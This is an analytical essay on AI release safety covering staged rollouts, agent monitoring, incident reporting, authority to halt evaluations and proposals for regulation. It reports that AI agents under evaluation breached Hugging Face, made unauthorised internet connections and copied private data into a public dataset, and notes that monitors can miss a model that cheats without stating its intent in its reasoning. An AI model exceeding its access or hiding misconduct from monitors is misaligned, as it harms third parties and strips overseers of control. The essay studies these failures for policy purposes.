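The developer could limit the risk by first releasing the chatbot to 1% of users for six months. If the chatbot is unsafe, this limited release would cause six overdoses and prevent two or three, for a net harm of about four. If it is safe, the release would probably cause none. As long as the developer heard about the overdoses, it could tell the two cases apart fairly well and then widen the release or end it. However, if the chatbot is safe, most families would wait six months for something that would have helped them.

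This is a strong argument for releasing the medical chatbot gradually. It is weaker when a simple test could have answered the question before release, as with Grok and probably with GPT-4o. It also holds only if the first users are few, the developer looks for the harm, victims can report it, and the developer can and will stop the release. Past releases have met each of these conditions only some of the time.

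### How well does staged release work?

Giving access to a few users first reduces exposure but can slow detection. The chatbot described earlier has ten million conversations a week and a failure rate of 0.1%. Releasing it to only 1% of users cuts dangerous answers from 10,000 a week to 100. If people report one failure in 50, the developer receives two reports a week instead of 200.

Suppose the developer needs 20 reports to recognise a pattern. This takes about 17 hours after a full release and ten weeks after the small release. In both cases, users receive about 1,000 dangerous answers before the developer notices, because only one in 50 is reported. The small release reduces the harm that occurs during the repair. If the repair takes a week, users receive 10,000 more dangerous answers after the full release and 100 more after the small one.

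The developer can prevent many more dangerous answers if it doesn't wait for reports. An accurate automatic check of 20,000 of the 100,000 weekly conversations in the small release would find about 20 failures in the first week. If the repair took another week, the total would be about 200 dangerous answers instead of 1,100. Staged release therefore works best when the developer closely monitors the small group.

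OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o fits this analysis. Testing with a small share of users limited exposure, but OpenAI measured the wrong thing. The full rollout took about a day, and evidence of a problem did not emerge until Sunday. If OpenAI had paused at 1% of ChatGPT's users, the trial would still have included about five million people, enough to reveal a common fault if the company had looked for it.

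OpenAI has since said that it will sometimes add an earlier phase for volunteers who want to give feedback. Volunteers may notice more than other users, but they are likely to be more enthusiastic and experienced, and few may be in a mental health crisis. A trial of a few weeks would also be too short to reveal the companion app's harm.

Restricting access to trusted users is another form of staged release, and it guards against misuse better than releasing to a random share of the public. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers, which kept those functions away from most criminals. A random 1% of the public would include some. OpenAI will learn less about how criminals would use the functions, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

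### What does monitoring catch?

Companies have greatly extended their monitoring of AI agents since the Hugging Face breach. In November OpenAI reported that it monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use where a model has access to tools. This closes much of the gap that the agents exploited in July, although some uses are still not monitored.

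These monitors depend partly on what a model reveals. They can easily flag a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, but one that cheats without writing this down is harder to catch. OpenAI therefore also measures how easily monitors can detect each model's mistakes and unsafe behaviour.

Agent monitoring checks for events, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden website, but slow harms may leave no single event to flag. Monitoring could show that someone talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening, but not whether that person used to spend those evenings with friends. It also doesn't work for downloaded models, because the developer never sees the conversations.

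Real conversations can still improve the tests used before release. Weidinger and colleagues see promise in Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models, and in WildBench, a benchmark that the research institute AllenAI built from real requests.

### Who reports an incident?

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the July intrusion three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Outsiders can notice harm before the developer does, but Hugging Face is a technology company that could investigate its own systems. A teenager whose classmates share a fake picture of her doesn't have those resources, and a person who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may not notice anything to report.

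Public records over-represent dramatic events for the same reason. The AI Incident Database, a collection of harms involving AI, lists the Hugging Face breach as incident 1604, with 12 separate reports attached. Such a record can help people learn what went wrong in a known case, but it can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many uses caused no harm. Drug-safety officials can at least compare reports with the number of doses given, but AI companies seldom publish comparable figures on use.

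Legal duties such as New York's 72-hour deadline should improve reporting of the worst incidents, but a company can report only what it has recognised. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. If the 72 hours had started on 20 July, the company would have met the deadline, even though one of its teams had seen warning signs in May. A duty to record and review near misses, such as an agent's first unauthorised connection to the internet, would address this delay more directly.

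### The power to stop, and the will to use it

Developers can withdraw hosted models quickly. OpenAI reduced the problem with GPT-4o within hours by changing the model's instructions, and restored the old version in about a day. It could restore the old version because it still had it, and that version behaved better.

Withdrawing a system doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. During the July breach, agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Shutting down the agents prevented further damage but couldn't recall any copies that strangers had made.

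Someone also has to decide to stop an evaluation. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff could have ended the evaluation but judged this unnecessary. The company has since written clearer rules on who may halt a run and who may restart it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under this rule, someone has to find a reason to continue, rather than a reason to stop as before. It will cause some unnecessary pauses, but a pause of a few hours does far less harm than another breach. If false alarms became so frequent that staff dismissed them out of habit, the rule would lose much of its value.

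### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an evidence dilemma. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The burden of proof determines the default while the evidence is incomplete, because either the developer must show that a system is safe enough or its critics must show that it is dangerous.

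Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that American legislation has largely stalled. Trump argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. His position leaves critics with most of the burden of proving harm. The fear of premature rules is reasonable, but when harm takes months to appear, waiting for proof means that the evidence comes from harm to the public, as it would with the companion app's 2.6 million users. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a law, although the White House could resist it.

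Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes shifting much of the burden to developers without stopping development. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits in medicine and science. He wants legislation that requires risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside companies. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed outside testers would carry out the tests. The authorities could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

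Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try this voluntarily, but for only 14 days. Two weeks could be enough to repeat many automated tests, but not to run a study of people. The shorter wait may reflect how long a company feels able to hold back alone while its competitors continue.

Under his plan, a company that obeyed the safety rules would still be liable for the harm it caused. This addresses costs borne by others better than testing alone does. In the earlier example, a developer that had to pay for all $30 million of the damage would no longer profit from the early release. But liability works poorly when victims can't identify the cause of their harm, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

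OpenAI's proposal for common capability thresholds would also put the burden on developers. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI thinks the first threshold should prioritize how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* responds to the fear of locking in bad rules by suggesting that agreed safeguards be adopted now and strengthened with experience. This is sensible as long as governments do revise the rules. Both companies would help shape standards that they and their competitors had to meet, so legislators have good reason to seek other advice.

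Some critics think even these proposals leave too much to developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. No safety argument from a developer would override such a ban. It makes the most sense if a single failure could be irreversible. Its supporters would still have to define "too powerful" in a way that testers could apply, which involves the same measurement problems as any other threshold.

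It seems reasonable to require more evidence before a release when a mistake would be harder to undo. A developer could change a hosted chatbot's tone on fairly modest evidence if it starts with a small group of users, looks for likely harms and can restore the old version within a day. It should have to provide much more evidence before publishing the weights of a model that might help with biological weapons, because it can't recall the copies if it later discovers a problem.

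The burden has to apply before release, however, because the Hugging Face breach happened during testing. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI accepts that these safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, so reviewers will still have to decide before release how much uncertainty to accept.
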